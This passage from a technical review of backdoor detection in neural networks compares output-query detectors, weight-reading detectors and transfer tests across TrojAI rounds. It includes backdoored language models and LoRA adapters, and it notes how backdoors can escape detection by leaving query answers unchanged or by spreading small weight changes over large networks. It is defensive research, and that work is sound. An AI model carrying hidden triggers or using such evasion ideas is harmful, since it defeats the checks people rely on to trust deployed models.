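One pattern was often too few, but using more than five helped little. The variant of Neural Cleanse tried every pair of classes and took about 30 minutes per traffic-sign network, compared with 20 milliseconds for the patterns. It performed worse even though the researchers supplied the trigger's size.

An attack that poisons fewer than half the images might be harder to detect. Kolouri and colleagues tested this on the digits by lowering the ratio of poisoned to clean images to 1%. With five patterns, the detector stayed above 95%, while the noise baseline fell to almost 60%.

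These results show that the patterns work on new triggers. On traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, the attacked class pairs were also new. The test networks otherwise closely resembled the training networks. They had the same makers, the same architecture and the same kind of attack, in which a small patch makes the network classify images of one class as another.

Kolouri and colleagues suggest, only as an intuition, that each pattern becomes a collection of many different triggers, and that a network that has learned to treat a trigger as a key feature of some class responds strongly to it. This can't be exactly right, since the detector also caught triggers that were not in the training networks. Perhaps poisoned networks become more sensitive to small, high-contrast patches in general.

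The early results for MNTD and the litmus patterns come from small models, nearly all image classifiers. MNTD's digit classifier has only two convolutional layers, and the Tiny-ImageNet networks classified only 45% of clean images correctly. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *ArcGen* that even among image classifiers, both methods do much worse on architectures missing from the proxies.

### Single pixels and adversarial patterns

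Some detectors skip query tuning and measure how easily small changes to an input affect the model's answers.

In *One-Pixel Signature*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020) start with a black image and change one pixel at a time. For each pixel, they try all 256 brightness levels and record the highest probability the model gives to each class. This produces one map per class, showing how far each pixel on its own can push the model towards that class. The maps of backdoored networks tended to have higher peaks. On a ten-class set of photographs, the average map peaked at 0.90 for backdoored networks and 0.07 for clean ones, but on handwritten digits the peaks were much closer, at 0.33 and 0.27.

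The classifier was trained on the maps of 300 clean and 300 backdoored networks (100 of each for photographs) with random patches as triggers, then tested on networks whose triggers were small pictures of clothes. It correctly classified 95.7% of the digit networks, 94.6% of the clothing networks, 88.5% of the traffic-sign networks and 88.7% of the photograph networks. Treating each class's map as a separate training example made it possible to use far fewer proxies. With 100 pairs, accuracy was 97% on traffic signs and 90% on photographs.

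The method needs only black-box access, but it requires many queries. Testing 256 levels for each of the 784 pixels in a digit image takes about 200,000, compared with ten for MNTD. A defender with a copy of the model can easily run that many, but on a paid service they could be expensive or conspicuous.

Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020), in *Cassandra*, use universal adversarial perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single faint pattern that changes a model's answer when someone adds it to almost any image. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor brings the boundaries between classes closer to ordinary images, so a backdoored model should be easier to fool. They measure this with a number they call attack difficulty:

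attack difficulty = size of the perturbation ÷ share of images it fools

If a pattern of size 80 fools a model on 80% of images, the attack difficulty is 100. If a pattern of size 40 fools another model on the same share of images, the attack difficulty is 50, and the lower number makes that model more suspicious. The detector combines this number with features that an ordinary image network extracts from the pattern, since the pattern may also contain traces of the trigger.

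Zhang and colleagues' detector was right about 94.4% of their own digit classifiers and 92.0% of the labelled models from TrojAI's first round, compared with 76.6% and 74.0% for Neural Cleanse. In a small preliminary round, NIST's server tested their detector on models that only NIST could see, and it got an AUC of 0.98. This result is more convincing than most in this section because somebody else had poisoned the models. However, NIST had also made the training models, and presumably made both sets the same way.

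*Cassandra* needs white-box access because it uses the inspected model's gradients to compute the perturbation, and it takes minutes per model instead of milliseconds. In return, the perturbation is specific to that model. In the journal version, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) criticise litmus patterns because the patterns stay fixed after training, which could make them fragile when the inspected models differ from the proxies. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) describes a way to adapt to each model with only black-box access. The defender tunes an alteration to the input images separately for every model, using gradients for the proxies and trial and error for the inspected model, and gives the resulting outputs to a meta-classifier.

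Random noise can also be more useful when the defender feeds it directly into a model's final layers. The detector in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) does this and looks for a class with unusual response statistics. It doesn't need gradients, but the defender needs access to those layers.

Results for Neural Cleanse vary widely between these studies. On handwritten digits, Xu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.92 and Kolouri and colleagues report 0.94 for their variant, while Huang and colleagues report that it classified only 60.5% of networks correctly. The studies used different triggers and different measures, and accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on the detection threshold. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of Neural Cleanse's poor performance to the difficulty of finding a good threshold. A learned detector can set its threshold from labelled proxies,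 so some of its advantage in accuracy may come from the threshold rather than from better features.

### Backdoors that don't change the answers

A detector that reads only outputs cannot distinguish a benign model f from a backdoored model f′ if they give identical answers to every query in the set. Then F(f) = F(f′), so both models get the same score, g(F(f)) = g(F(f′)), even with a better meta-classifier or more proxies.

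MNTD queries a model on only ten of the 256⁷⁸⁴ possible digit images. If an attacker could make the model misbehave only when one exact pattern is present, and leave it unchanged on all other inputs, the ten answers would almost certainly stay the same. More queries help only if the clean and backdoored models answer at least one of them differently. Each of the 200,000 queries used for a one-pixel signature is a black image with one altered pixel, so a backdoor that needs a whole square of pixels could leave every answer unchanged.

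The detectors in this section succeed because ordinary poisoning, which trains the model on triggered images, also shifts its answers to inputs without the trigger, whether or not they resemble it. Query tuning finds inputs where this shift is large. Even a backdoor that affected only triggered inputs would have to change the model's parameters, because two models with the same architecture and identical parameters behave the same on every input.

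## Detectors that read a model's weights

A defender with a copy of the model can read its parameters instead of sending it queries. Most parameters are weights, the numbers by which a network multiplies the signals passing from one layer to the next. Reading them requires no input data and no guess about what the trigger looks like. Finding a backdoor this way is hard because a network can have millions of weights, and training changes nearly all of them whether or not the model has a backdoor.

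### A signature in the last layer

In one common case, theory predicts which weights a backdoor will change. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. To score a class, the network multiplies the features from the previous layer by that class's row and adds up the results. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, worked out what poisoning does to these rows. Each training image changes the row Wᵢ of class i as follows:

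Wᵢ ← Wᵢ + η·(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)·z

Here z is the list of features, yᵢ is 1 if the image's label is class i and 0 otherwise, ŷᵢ is the network's predicted probability for class i, and η is a small step size. The bracket is positive only for the labelled class, so each row moves towards the features of images labelled with its class and away from the features of all other images.

In a benign network, the "stop sign" row moves only towards the features of stop signs. In a poisoned network, the attacker has put the target label on triggered images from every class. These images keep many of their original features, so the target's row moves towards the features of every kind of sign. In most image classifiers, the features come from a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Moving towards features that are never negative makes weights larger, so the target's row should have an unusually large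 sum.

Fields and colleagues look for such a row with a standard test for outliers. They average each row and compute

Q = (largest average − second largest) ÷ (largest average − smallest)

Suppose a classifier has eight classes. Seven of the averages range from 0.01 to 0.04, and the eighth is 0.09. Then Q is 0.05 ÷ 0.08, or about 0.63. With eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence.

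The researchers tried this on 174 backdoored and 502 benign models from TrojAI. When the trigger was a coloured polygon, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored models and flagged 3.8% of the benign ones. For Instagram-style filters, the paper's text and its table of error rates both report that 9% of benign models were flagged, but the text reports 2% of backdoored models missed and the table reports 16.3%. The higher figure fits better with the researchers' remark that more of the filter models had low Q values.

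The test failed on an age classifier. The target's row had grown and the other rows had shrunk, as the theory predicts, but the target's row had started abnormally small, so it did not stand out. A defender with a benign version of the same network could have seen the change. The theory also assumes that the trigger works on images of every class. If the trigger only turns class 2 into class 3, the row for class 3 gains the features of just one other class.

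The signature doesn't seem to appear in every kind of model either. In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) looked for it in nine backdoored models that check program code for defects or duplicates. They didn't find it, even in models whose pretrained weights were frozen during the poisoning.

This test needs no proxies. However, Reese and colleagues note that the ordinary variation between rows depends on the architecture and the dataset, so a defender can set a better threshold with a large collection of labelled models. The defender can also use such a collection to look for signs of poisoning in the other layers.

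### Statistics for every layer

It is harder to predict how a backdoor will show up in the rest of the network. Huster and colleagues tested whether backdoored image classifiers from TrojAI's round 11 had larger weights than clean ones, as might be expected of models that have to react strongly to a small trigger. They used the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights. The average norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that a detector using them was right only half the time. But a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, classified 64% of unseen models correctly when given each layer's norm separately, so the norms did contain some information about the poisoning.

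A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) used many more such measurements in TrojAI. Reese and colleagues describe a procedure along these lines:

1. Take the weights of one layer, or of one channel within a layer. Channels can reveal small local changes, while whole layers give fewer numbers to work with.
2. Compute simple statistics, such as the smallest and largest weight, the mean, the median, the standard deviation and several norms.
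3. Arrange the weights as a matrix and compute its largest singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies signals in different directions.
4. Join the numbers from all layers into one list per model, and train a classifier such as boosted trees on the lists from labelled models. Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it.

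One of the measurements is the stable rank, which shows how evenly a layer spreads its amplification over different directions. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. A layer with singular values 2, 2, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. If poisoning strengthens one direction and the values become 4, 2, 1 and 1, the stable rank falls to 22 ÷ 16, or about 1.4. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found a similar concentration in poisoned LoRA adapters.

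The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array, and there are several ways to flatten it into a matrix. The choice doesn't affect the mean or the largest weight, but it changes the singular values. A defender therefore has to flatten every model's weights the same way.

These statistics also reflect things other than backdoors. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) used boosted trees to predict the test accuracy of small image classifiers. According to *A Case for Dataset Specific Profiling* (2022), simple summary statistics of the weights accounted for over 98% of the variation in accuracy (R² above 0.98). This is another reason for a defender to match the accuracy of the benign and backdoored proxies. Reese and colleagues add that compressing a model, for example by deleting small weights or storing them with fewer digits, can create patterns that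 resemble a backdoor or hide one.

### Using the weights themselves as features

Huster and colleagues wondered whether summary statistics were necessary at all. They treated every weight as a feature and tried to separate clean from backdoored models with logistic regression, which computes

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + b))

where w₁, w₂ and so on are a model's weights, and training sets the coefficients c₁, c₂, … and the constant b. The weights have to correspond from one model to the next, so each architecture needs its own detector. A model may have tens or hundreds of millions of weights, far too many for a few hundred training models, so the researchers reduce the number in two steps.

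**Selecting tensors.** A tensor is one block of weights, such as a layer's matrix. The researchers train a separate classifier on each tensor, test it on held-out models, and keep the 25 tensors whose classifiers do best. Without this step, a word-embedding matrix with 20 million weights could crowd out a more informative tensor with only 64.

**Selecting weights.** Within those tensors, they measure how well each weight alone separates the two groups. They keep the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction, because a weight that is nearly always lower in backdoored models is as useful as one that is nearly always higher.

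They also divide each tensor by its standard deviation, so that a model doesn't get a high score merely because all its weights are large.

Selecting from so many weights is risky when there are few proxies, because some weights can separate benign models from backdoored ones by chance. Suppose a defender has ten models of each kind and examines 20 million weights unrelated to the backdoor. For each weight, there are 184,756 ways to choose which ten of the twenty models have the higher values, and two of these separate the groups perfectly. The defender should therefore expect 20,000,000 × 2 ÷ 184,756 ≈ 216 weights to separate the groups perfectly. With 25 models of each kind, the expected number is practically zero.

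This may help explain why the method generally needed about 50 training models to work well. TrojAI's round 9 had only about 23 models for each of its nine combinations of task and language-model architecture, and many of the detectors did poorly. When Huster and colleagues added models from the test set to the training set, every detector reached an AUC of at least 0.6, but the average was only 0.77.

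### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its relatives

Subtracting the parent's weights from those of each fine-tuned model raised the linear detector's AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 on object detection in round 10, and from 0.90 to 0.97 on question answering in round 15.

Subtracting the parent's weights probably helps because it is done before dividing by the standard deviation. On its own, subtraction shifts a given weight by the same amount in every model, so it doesn't change which models a linear classifier can separate. Suppose one model trained for longer than another, so that all its changes from the parent are twice as large. Dividing the raw weights by their standard deviation hardly affects this difference, because the parent's much larger weights dominate. After subtraction, only the changes remain, and dividing them by their standard deviation removes the factor of two.

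Most of these changes may still have nothing to do with a backdoor. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same language model, ranking every token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary by how strongly each fine-tune's changes acted on it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Fine-tuning the same model tends to strengthen the same directions whatever the task.

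Khilar deals with this by comparing the inspected model with a few clean fine-tunes. For each token, the method computes how many standard deviations the inspected model's value is above the clean average. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models from two small language-model families, the token with the highest value was part of the trigger phrase. The method doesn't require backdoored proxies and, unlike the classifiers above, gives the defender a candidate trigger to test.

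Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, also uses only clean fine-tunes for comparison. A script summarises the inspected model's changes on one page, and a large language model reads the page and classifies the changes as suspicious or not. This method flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions of a model with 270 million parameters and 7 of 320 clean ones, but none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. A simple rule-based script using the same page did almost as well, so detection seems to depend mostly on making the right comparison. An earlier experiment by Bulut supports this: a language model given the weights of one backdoored and one clean fine-tune picked the backdoored one in 17 of 17 pairs, but flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models when it judged each model alone.

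Xu and colleagues found that training a detector on benign proxies alone was unreliable, but their detector used model outputs rather than weights, and their models did not share a base model. Bulut's clean models were also fine-tuned with the same settings as the inspected models, whereas a model from an unknown source may have been trained with different ones.

### When neurons change places

Models trained from scratch have no parent model whose weights can be subtracted, and their neurons end up in different orders. A network with one input x and two hidden neurons shows why the order matters. The first neuron computes ReLU(2x), the second computes ReLU(−x), and the output is 3 times the first plus 5 times the second. If x is 1, the neurons give 2 and 0, so the output is 3 × 2 + 5 × 0 = 6.

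Swapping the neurons changes the first-layer weights from (2, −1) to (−1, 2) and the second-layer weights from (3, 5) to (5, 3). If x is 1, the neurons now give 0 and 2, and the output is still 6. The two networks give the same output for every input, although all four weights have changed. In larger networks, one can reorder the neurons of each hidden layer independently in this way, as *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) explains.

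Suppose a backdoor raises the weight of 2 to 2.6. The first position contains 2 or −1 in a benign network and 2.6 or −1 in a backdoored one, depending on the order of the neurons. A detector that reads only this position will miss the backdoor about half the time.

To solve this, Huster and colleagues sort the weights in each tensor from smallest to largest. The first layer is then (−1, 2) in both versions of the benign network and (−1, 2.6) in both versions of the backdoored network, so the second position always distinguishes the two networks.

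Sorting also discards which outgoing weight belongs to which neuron. A network with first-layer weights (2, −1) and second-layer weights (5, 3) gives 10 when x is 1, unlike the original, but the two networks have the same weights after sorting.

Huster and colleagues measured both effects. The first four rows below are for models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition whose organisers trained every model from scratch. The last three are for models from TrojAI's round 11, which were fine-tuned from shared parent models.

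| Models | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, five-layer network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, ResNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs, vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Round 11, vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting fixed the detector's poor results on three of the four groups trained from scratch, but made its results considerably worse on two of the fine-tuned groups. How much worse is uncertain, because the detector with sorting scored 0.99 on round 11's official test set. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

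The pattern has exceptions. The ResNets for CIFAR-100 started from random weights, but the detector separated the clean and backdoored models perfectly without sorting. The same was true of the game-playing agents in TrojAI's round 14, possibly because some weights have the same position in every model. For instance, the number that the last layer adds to the score for class 3 always belongs to class 3. A backdoor that changes such numbers would be visible whatever the order of the hidden neurons.

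Huster and colleagues trained the detector on one kind of trigger and tested it on another. It still separated poisoned models from clean ones, with AUCs between 0.83 and 1.00 on models that classify clothes.

ICSI's statistics largely avoid the problem, because a layer's mean, norm and singular values don't depend on the order of its neurons. A team from the research institute SRI International took a third approach and built neural networks that read weights and give the same answer for any order. For three weights, a general formula with all squares and products has 13 adjustable coefficients. Requiring the same answer for every order leaves four: one each for a constant, the sum of the weights, the sum of their squares and the square of their sum.

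SRI's network got an AUC of 0.80 from the raw weights of malware detectors that classify PDF files, and 0.67 from histograms of the weights and eigenvalues. ICSI's simpler statistics reached 0.99 on PDF malware. Reese and colleagues suspect that one problem with SRI's network was a further assumption, that the order of the layers doesn't matter either. The raw-weight version also needed more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory to hold its intermediate results for ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights.

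### Results by round

The table below gives the AUCs for ICSI's detector and for the basic version of Huster and colleagues' detector, which subtracts the parent model's weights when there is a parent and doesn't sort the weights. The last column gives the best score that Huster and colleagues list for a competing method.

| TrojAI round | ICSI's layer statistics | Linear detector | Best competing method |
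|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | not reported | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | not reported | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12, PDF malware | 0.99 | not reported | not reported |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, game-playing agents | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, game-playing agents | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17, malware | 0.99 | not reported | not reported |
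| 18, malware | 0.72 | not reported | not reported |

These are good results for such simple methods, especially as the linear detector used the same design in every round while many competitors adapted theirs. ICSI's detector was also fast on round 12, which took about ten minutes in total, but round 13 took 34 hours because there were so many features and singular values to compute.

The networks in round 12 had only two to seven layers. ICSI's detector did worst in round 18, which appears to be the round on botnet traffic, where the networks were ResNets with 18 or 34 layers. The detector was often confident and wrong in that round. Its cross-entropy, which penalises such mistakes heavily, was 0.97, while answering "50%" for every model would have scored 0.69.

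Round 13 is the most informative failure, because the linear detector had done well on the same task in round 10. None of its seven versions scored above 0.56, and the only method to pass 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion. NIST had changed several things at once:

- **New images.** Some models looked for objects in aerial photographs and others for invented traffic signs on street scenes.
- **More kinds of backdoor.** A trigger could change an object's label, make the object disappear, move the box around it, or add a box where there was no object.
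- **Few examples.** There were 128 training models spread over three architectures.
- **More spare capacity.** Majurski (2023), in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, told participants that the networks had more unused capacity than those trained on COCO, the everyday photographs used in round 10.

Huster and colleagues blame differences between the training and test models, including different triggers. That seems plausible, but we can't tell from this round how much each difference contributed.

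### Why larger models are harder to check

ICSI also measured detection accuracy on models of different sizes, using the same dataset and type of trigger, and found that it fell as the models grew. The team's explanation is that many tiny weight changes can produce a strong backdoor in a large network, while a small one needs bigger changes to individual weights.

As a simplified example, suppose the trigger has to raise one class's score by 10, and every signal entering the layer is 1. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over 10 weights must raise each by 1, but over 10,000 weights, each needs to rise by only 0.001. If each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 across benign models, a change of 1 is obvious, but a change of 0.001 is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

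The detector can add the weights together, but this also adds up their random variation. If the total change is D, the normal variation of each weight is s, and there are n weights, the sum shifts by

D ÷ (s × √n)

standard deviations. That is about 32 for 10 weights but only 1 for 10,000, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76. If the detector keeps just 1,000 of the 10,000 weights, the AUC drops to about 0.59. Ordinary poisoning may not spread the changes this evenly, but a larger network leaves more room for it to do so.

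Reese and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the measured trend with model size. Larger models also produce more features, so the detector needs more proxy models to avoid overfitting. Its accuracy could fall simply because the number of proxies stays the same. Different architectures aren't strictly comparable either, and backdoors may be easier to detect in ResNets than in VGG networks of similar size. Isolating the effect of size would require widening a single architecture step by step, with a fixed number of features and plenty of proxies.

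The difficulty of the task may matter as much as the size of the network. Reese and colleagues argue that a network working at full capacity has little room for a backdoor, whereas one with an easy task has many weights it barely needs. Some of Huster and colleagues' results fit this. Even with sorting, they found backdoors less reliably in five-layer digit classifiers than in the larger ResNets that classified photographs, perhaps because digits are easy to classify. On question answering in round 9, they did better with two simpler language models, Electra and DistilBERT, than with the more complex RoBERTa.

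Khilar cites a study of adapters in which AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.65 as the language model grew from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues similarly conclude that, across TrojAI, weight analysis worked best on small models with a reference set, while trigger inversion was arguably more successful as the models grew.

Huster and colleagues suggest avoiding models much larger than the task requires, though nobody seems to have tested this precaution. Someone commissioning a digit classifier could insist on a small network, but a general-purpose language model downloaded to sort customer complaints will have far more capacity than the task needs.

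## Testing on attacks, data and architectures left out of training

Most of the results so far come from test models that closely resemble the proxies. To find out whether a detector transfers, a defender has to test it on a whole kind of attack, dataset or architecture that was left out of training, not just on randomly held-out models.

Leaving a whole attack type out of training simulates an attack that the defender never thought of, which a random split doesn't do. Suppose a defender has 200 benign models, 100 models with a sticker backdoor and 100 with a colour-filter backdoor, and describes each model by two features. Stickers raise the first feature from about 0 to about 1, and filters do the same to the second. If the defender trains on a random 80% of the models, including about 80 with each backdoor, the detector learns to flag a model when either feature is high, and its AUC on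 the remaining 20% is 1.0. If the defender instead removes all the filter models from training, but keeps the same features and method, the detector learns to use only the first feature. It then can't tell filter models from benign ones, and its AUC on them is 0.5.

*PEFTGuard* (2024) describes a neural network that detects backdoors from the raw weight changes in LoRA adapters. When adapters from a single attack were split 80/20 into training and test sets, its AUC was at least 0.996 for each of four attacks on adapters that sort news by topic. In *Z-PEFT* (2026), Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues trained the same detector on one of these attacks at a time and tested it on the other three. Its average AUC fell to 0.82, and the lowest was 0.66.

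A defender can run a stricter test like this:

1. Record each model's attack family, dataset, architecture, parent model and training recipe.
2. Pick one value, such as "colour filter" or "ResNet", and remove every proxy that has it. This has to come before query tuning or weight selection, or the removed models will still influence the detector.
3. Train on the remaining proxies and test on the removed kind.
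4. Repeat for the other values, and look at the worst result as well as the average, because the attacker chooses the attack.
5. Remove two or three things at once, since a stranger's model will probably differ in several ways.

The defender also shouldn't adjust the finished detector to suit the held-out models. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) trains a classifier of language models' internal activity on a single jailbreak backdoor, then applies it to other backdoored models without retraining or recalibrating it.

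Leaving an attack out of training changes only the backdoored test models, since the benign ones can still be trained the same way as the benign proxies. Leaving out an architecture or dataset changes the benign test models too, so the detector may also mistake unfamiliar benign models for backdoored ones. New architectures should therefore be harder for the detector than new attacks, and they are in most of the image-classifier studies below.

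Many researchers test on too narrow a range of models to notice such problems. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences of all kinds, found that 73% of defences were evaluated only on MNIST or CIFAR-10. In the review's own experiments, defences that worked on MNIST often failed on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and those that handled patch triggers performed poorly against more complex ones.

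### Changing one thing at a time

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on several kinds of model that its proxies didn't cover. These are the AUCs on their two image tasks:

| What differed from the proxies | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (familiar pasted triggers) | 0.998 | 0.920 |
| Apple-shaped trigger | 0.967 | 0.894 |
| Marks in the corners | 0.987 | 0.931 |
| Diagonal trigger | 0.998 | 0.976 |
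| Heart-shaped trigger | 0.990 | 0.938 |
| Watermark | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Backdoor shifts every class to the next | above 0.999 | 0.986 |
| Attacker retrains a finished model | above 0.999 | 0.989 |
| Backdoor stays dormant until fine-tuning | 0.991 | 0.928 |
| Proxies use substitute data, pasted triggers | 0.988 | 0.834 |

The new trigger shapes hardly affected detection. They change many more pixels than the proxies' small squares, yet four of the five were easier to detect on CIFAR-10 than the familiar triggers. The researchers also tried triggers made of separate pieces. Altering the beginning, middle and end of spoken commands lowered the AUC from 0.999 to 0.932, while adding "yes" at the start and "oh" at the end of film reviews raised it from 0.892 to 0.943.

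Each backdoored proxy sent every triggered input to one class, so MNTD had not been trained on backdoors that shift each class to the next. It still detected them with an AUC of at least 0.986 on digits, photographs and electricity data. Neural Cleanse had an AUC just above 0.5 on the digits and photographs, because this attack makes no single class stand out. The attack didn't work well on spoken commands or film reviews, so there was no effective backdoor to detect on those tasks.

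The next two rows of the table cover different ways of getting the backdoor into the model. In one attack, the attacker has a finished model but not its training data. They compute a trigger that strongly affects the model, reconstruct plausible inputs from the model, and retrain it on those inputs with and without the trigger. In the other, a latent attack, the attacker prepares a model that seems harmless until the buyer fine-tunes it for their own task, which activates the backdoor. The latent attack appeared after Xu and colleagues first proposed MNTD, so they can't have designed the method around it. However, both attacks used small patches as triggers, much like those in the proxies. These tests are good evidence about new ways of inserting a familiar kind of backdoor, but an unknown attacker might also use an unfamiliar trigger.

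#### Substitute data

A defender may have no data from the source that supplied the inspected model's training data. To simulate this, the researchers trained proxy models for digits on USPS, an older collection of handwritten digits, and proxy models for photographs on ten Tiny-ImageNet classes that they matched by hand to the classes in CIFAR-10. Tiny-ImageNet has no aeroplanes or horses, so they used rockets and camels.

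The digit detector was almost unaffected. On CIFAR-10, the AUC fell from 0.920 to 0.834 for pasted triggers, but only from 0.955 to 0.938 for blended triggers. A shortage of images probably doesn't explain the drop, because the ten substitute classes contain 5,000 training images and the original proxies had only 1,000.

#### New architectures

To test the detector on unseen architectures, Xu and colleagues used networks that classify ImageNet photographs as dogs or cats. They trained the detector on five architectures and tested it on a sixth, leaving out each of the six in turn. The AUCs on the left-out architectures were 0.81 for ResNet-18, 0.82 for DenseNet-169, 0.84 for ResNet-50, 0.86 for GoogLeNet, 0.88 for MobileNet and 0.90 for DenseNet-121.

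These AUCs are imprecise because each test had only 16 benign and 16 backdoored models. For ResNet-18, the detector correctly ranked 208 of the 256 pairs of one benign and one backdoored model. With so few models, an AUC near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the true value could easily be 0.75 or 0.95. The tests are too small to show which architecture was hardest, but the average of 0.85 is more reliable.

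It also doesn't show how much the new architecture lowered the AUC, because the researchers don't give an AUC for dog-and-cat networks with an architecture used in training. Only the architecture was new, since the backdoors came from the same random formula as the proxies' and the photographs came from the same collection.

### New sizes and kinds of trigger

The unseen triggers in Kolouri and colleagues' main tests were the same size as the training triggers. Detection on traffic-sign networks got worse when the sizes differed. Five patterns trained on triggers seven pixels wide had an AUC of 0.83 on triggers five pixels wide, and five patterns trained on the smaller triggers had an AUC of 0.80 on the larger ones. With matching sizes, five patterns had scored 0.88 or 0.96, depending on the architecture.

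MNTD worked despite much larger changes in trigger shape, perhaps because its proxies had triggers of several sizes. If every training trigger is five pixels wide, training can tune the queries to that width. The experiments differ in other ways too, but varying the trigger size takes the defender almost no extra effort.

Kolouri and colleagues also trained the patterns on one fixed network design and tested them on networks with random depths and layer widths. The test networks included 300 clean and 300 poisoned ones resembling VGG, and 200 clean and 200 poisoned ones resembling ResNet. The patterns still worked within the same family but worked less well across families, and the researchers recommend training on the type of architecture one expects to inspect.

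Huster and colleagues tested how well a linear, weight-based detector transfers between triggers. They trained 400 small networks from scratch on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes. The backdoored networks had either a checkerboard trigger, which changes the picture little in total, or a watermark, which changes no single pixel by much. They trained the detector on clean models and models with one trigger, then tested it on other clean models and models with the other trigger.

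| Network | Trained on | Tested on | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

Without sorting, the detector did very poorly on these networks even when the triggers matched, so its low scores on unseen triggers aren't failures of transfer. With sorting, it was almost perfect in three of the four tests. Transfer can also depend on direction. On the fully connected networks, a detector trained on checkerboards caught every watermark, but one trained on watermarks was much less reliable at catching checkerboards, so a defender who tests only one direction could be misled.

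### Why detectors fail on new architectures

MNTD's performance fell only moderately on new architectures in the dog-and-cat tests, but Yang and colleagues found much bigger drops in larger tests. In a preliminary test on German traffic signs, MNTD's AUC was 0.98 on a simple convolutional network but between 0.47 and 0.55 on three other architectures.

In the main experiment, they trained each detector on three architectures (a simple convolutional network, SENet18 and ResNet18) and tested it on those and on three others (MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0). They used 256 benign and 256 backdoored proxies for each training architecture, with attacks drawn in the same way as for MNTD. The table gives the average AUC over the three architectures in each group. It includes ArcGen, the researchers' own detector.

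| Task and trigger | MNTD, seen | MNTD, unseen | Litmus patterns, seen | Litmus patterns, unseen | ArcGen, seen | ArcGen, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pasted | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Traffic signs, blended | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Digits, pasted | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Digits, blended | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
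| CIFAR-10, pasted | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

On traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the two older methods often did little better than guessing on unseen architectures. This is hard to reconcile with Kolouri and colleagues' finding that their patterns lost only some sensitivity on traffic signs. The two studies used different architectures and attacks, and Yang and colleagues ran the older methods themselves, possibly with unsuitable settings. MNTD also scored far below its original 0.92 on CIFAR-10 architectures it had seen, so part of the problem may be that one detector had to handle three larger architectures with fewer proxies for each.

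Some architectures may also be hard to check for backdoors, whether or not the detector was trained on them. Yang and colleagues tested MM-BD, which uses no proxies and looks for a class that the network can favour over all others by an unusually large margin. It too scored only 0.49 on EfficientNetB0 for traffic signs and 0.45 for CIFAR-10. But training on an architecture clearly matters too. When the researchers included MobileNetV2 among the proxies for traffic signs, MNTD's AUC on it was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with about 0.55 in two experiments that left it out.

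Yang and colleagues think the cause is that the same queries produce different patterns of answers in different architectures. When they plotted the features, the models grouped by architecture. A rule that separates benign from backdoored models in one group may misclassify models in another.

### How ArcGen aligns the features

Yang and colleagues designed ArcGen to remove information about a model's architecture from its answers while keeping information about backdoors. Like MNTD, it tunes a set of queries and uses the inspected model only as a black box. It then processes the answers in several further ways.

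**Alignment layers.** A small two-layer network converts the model's answers into a new list of features, and the detector sees only those.

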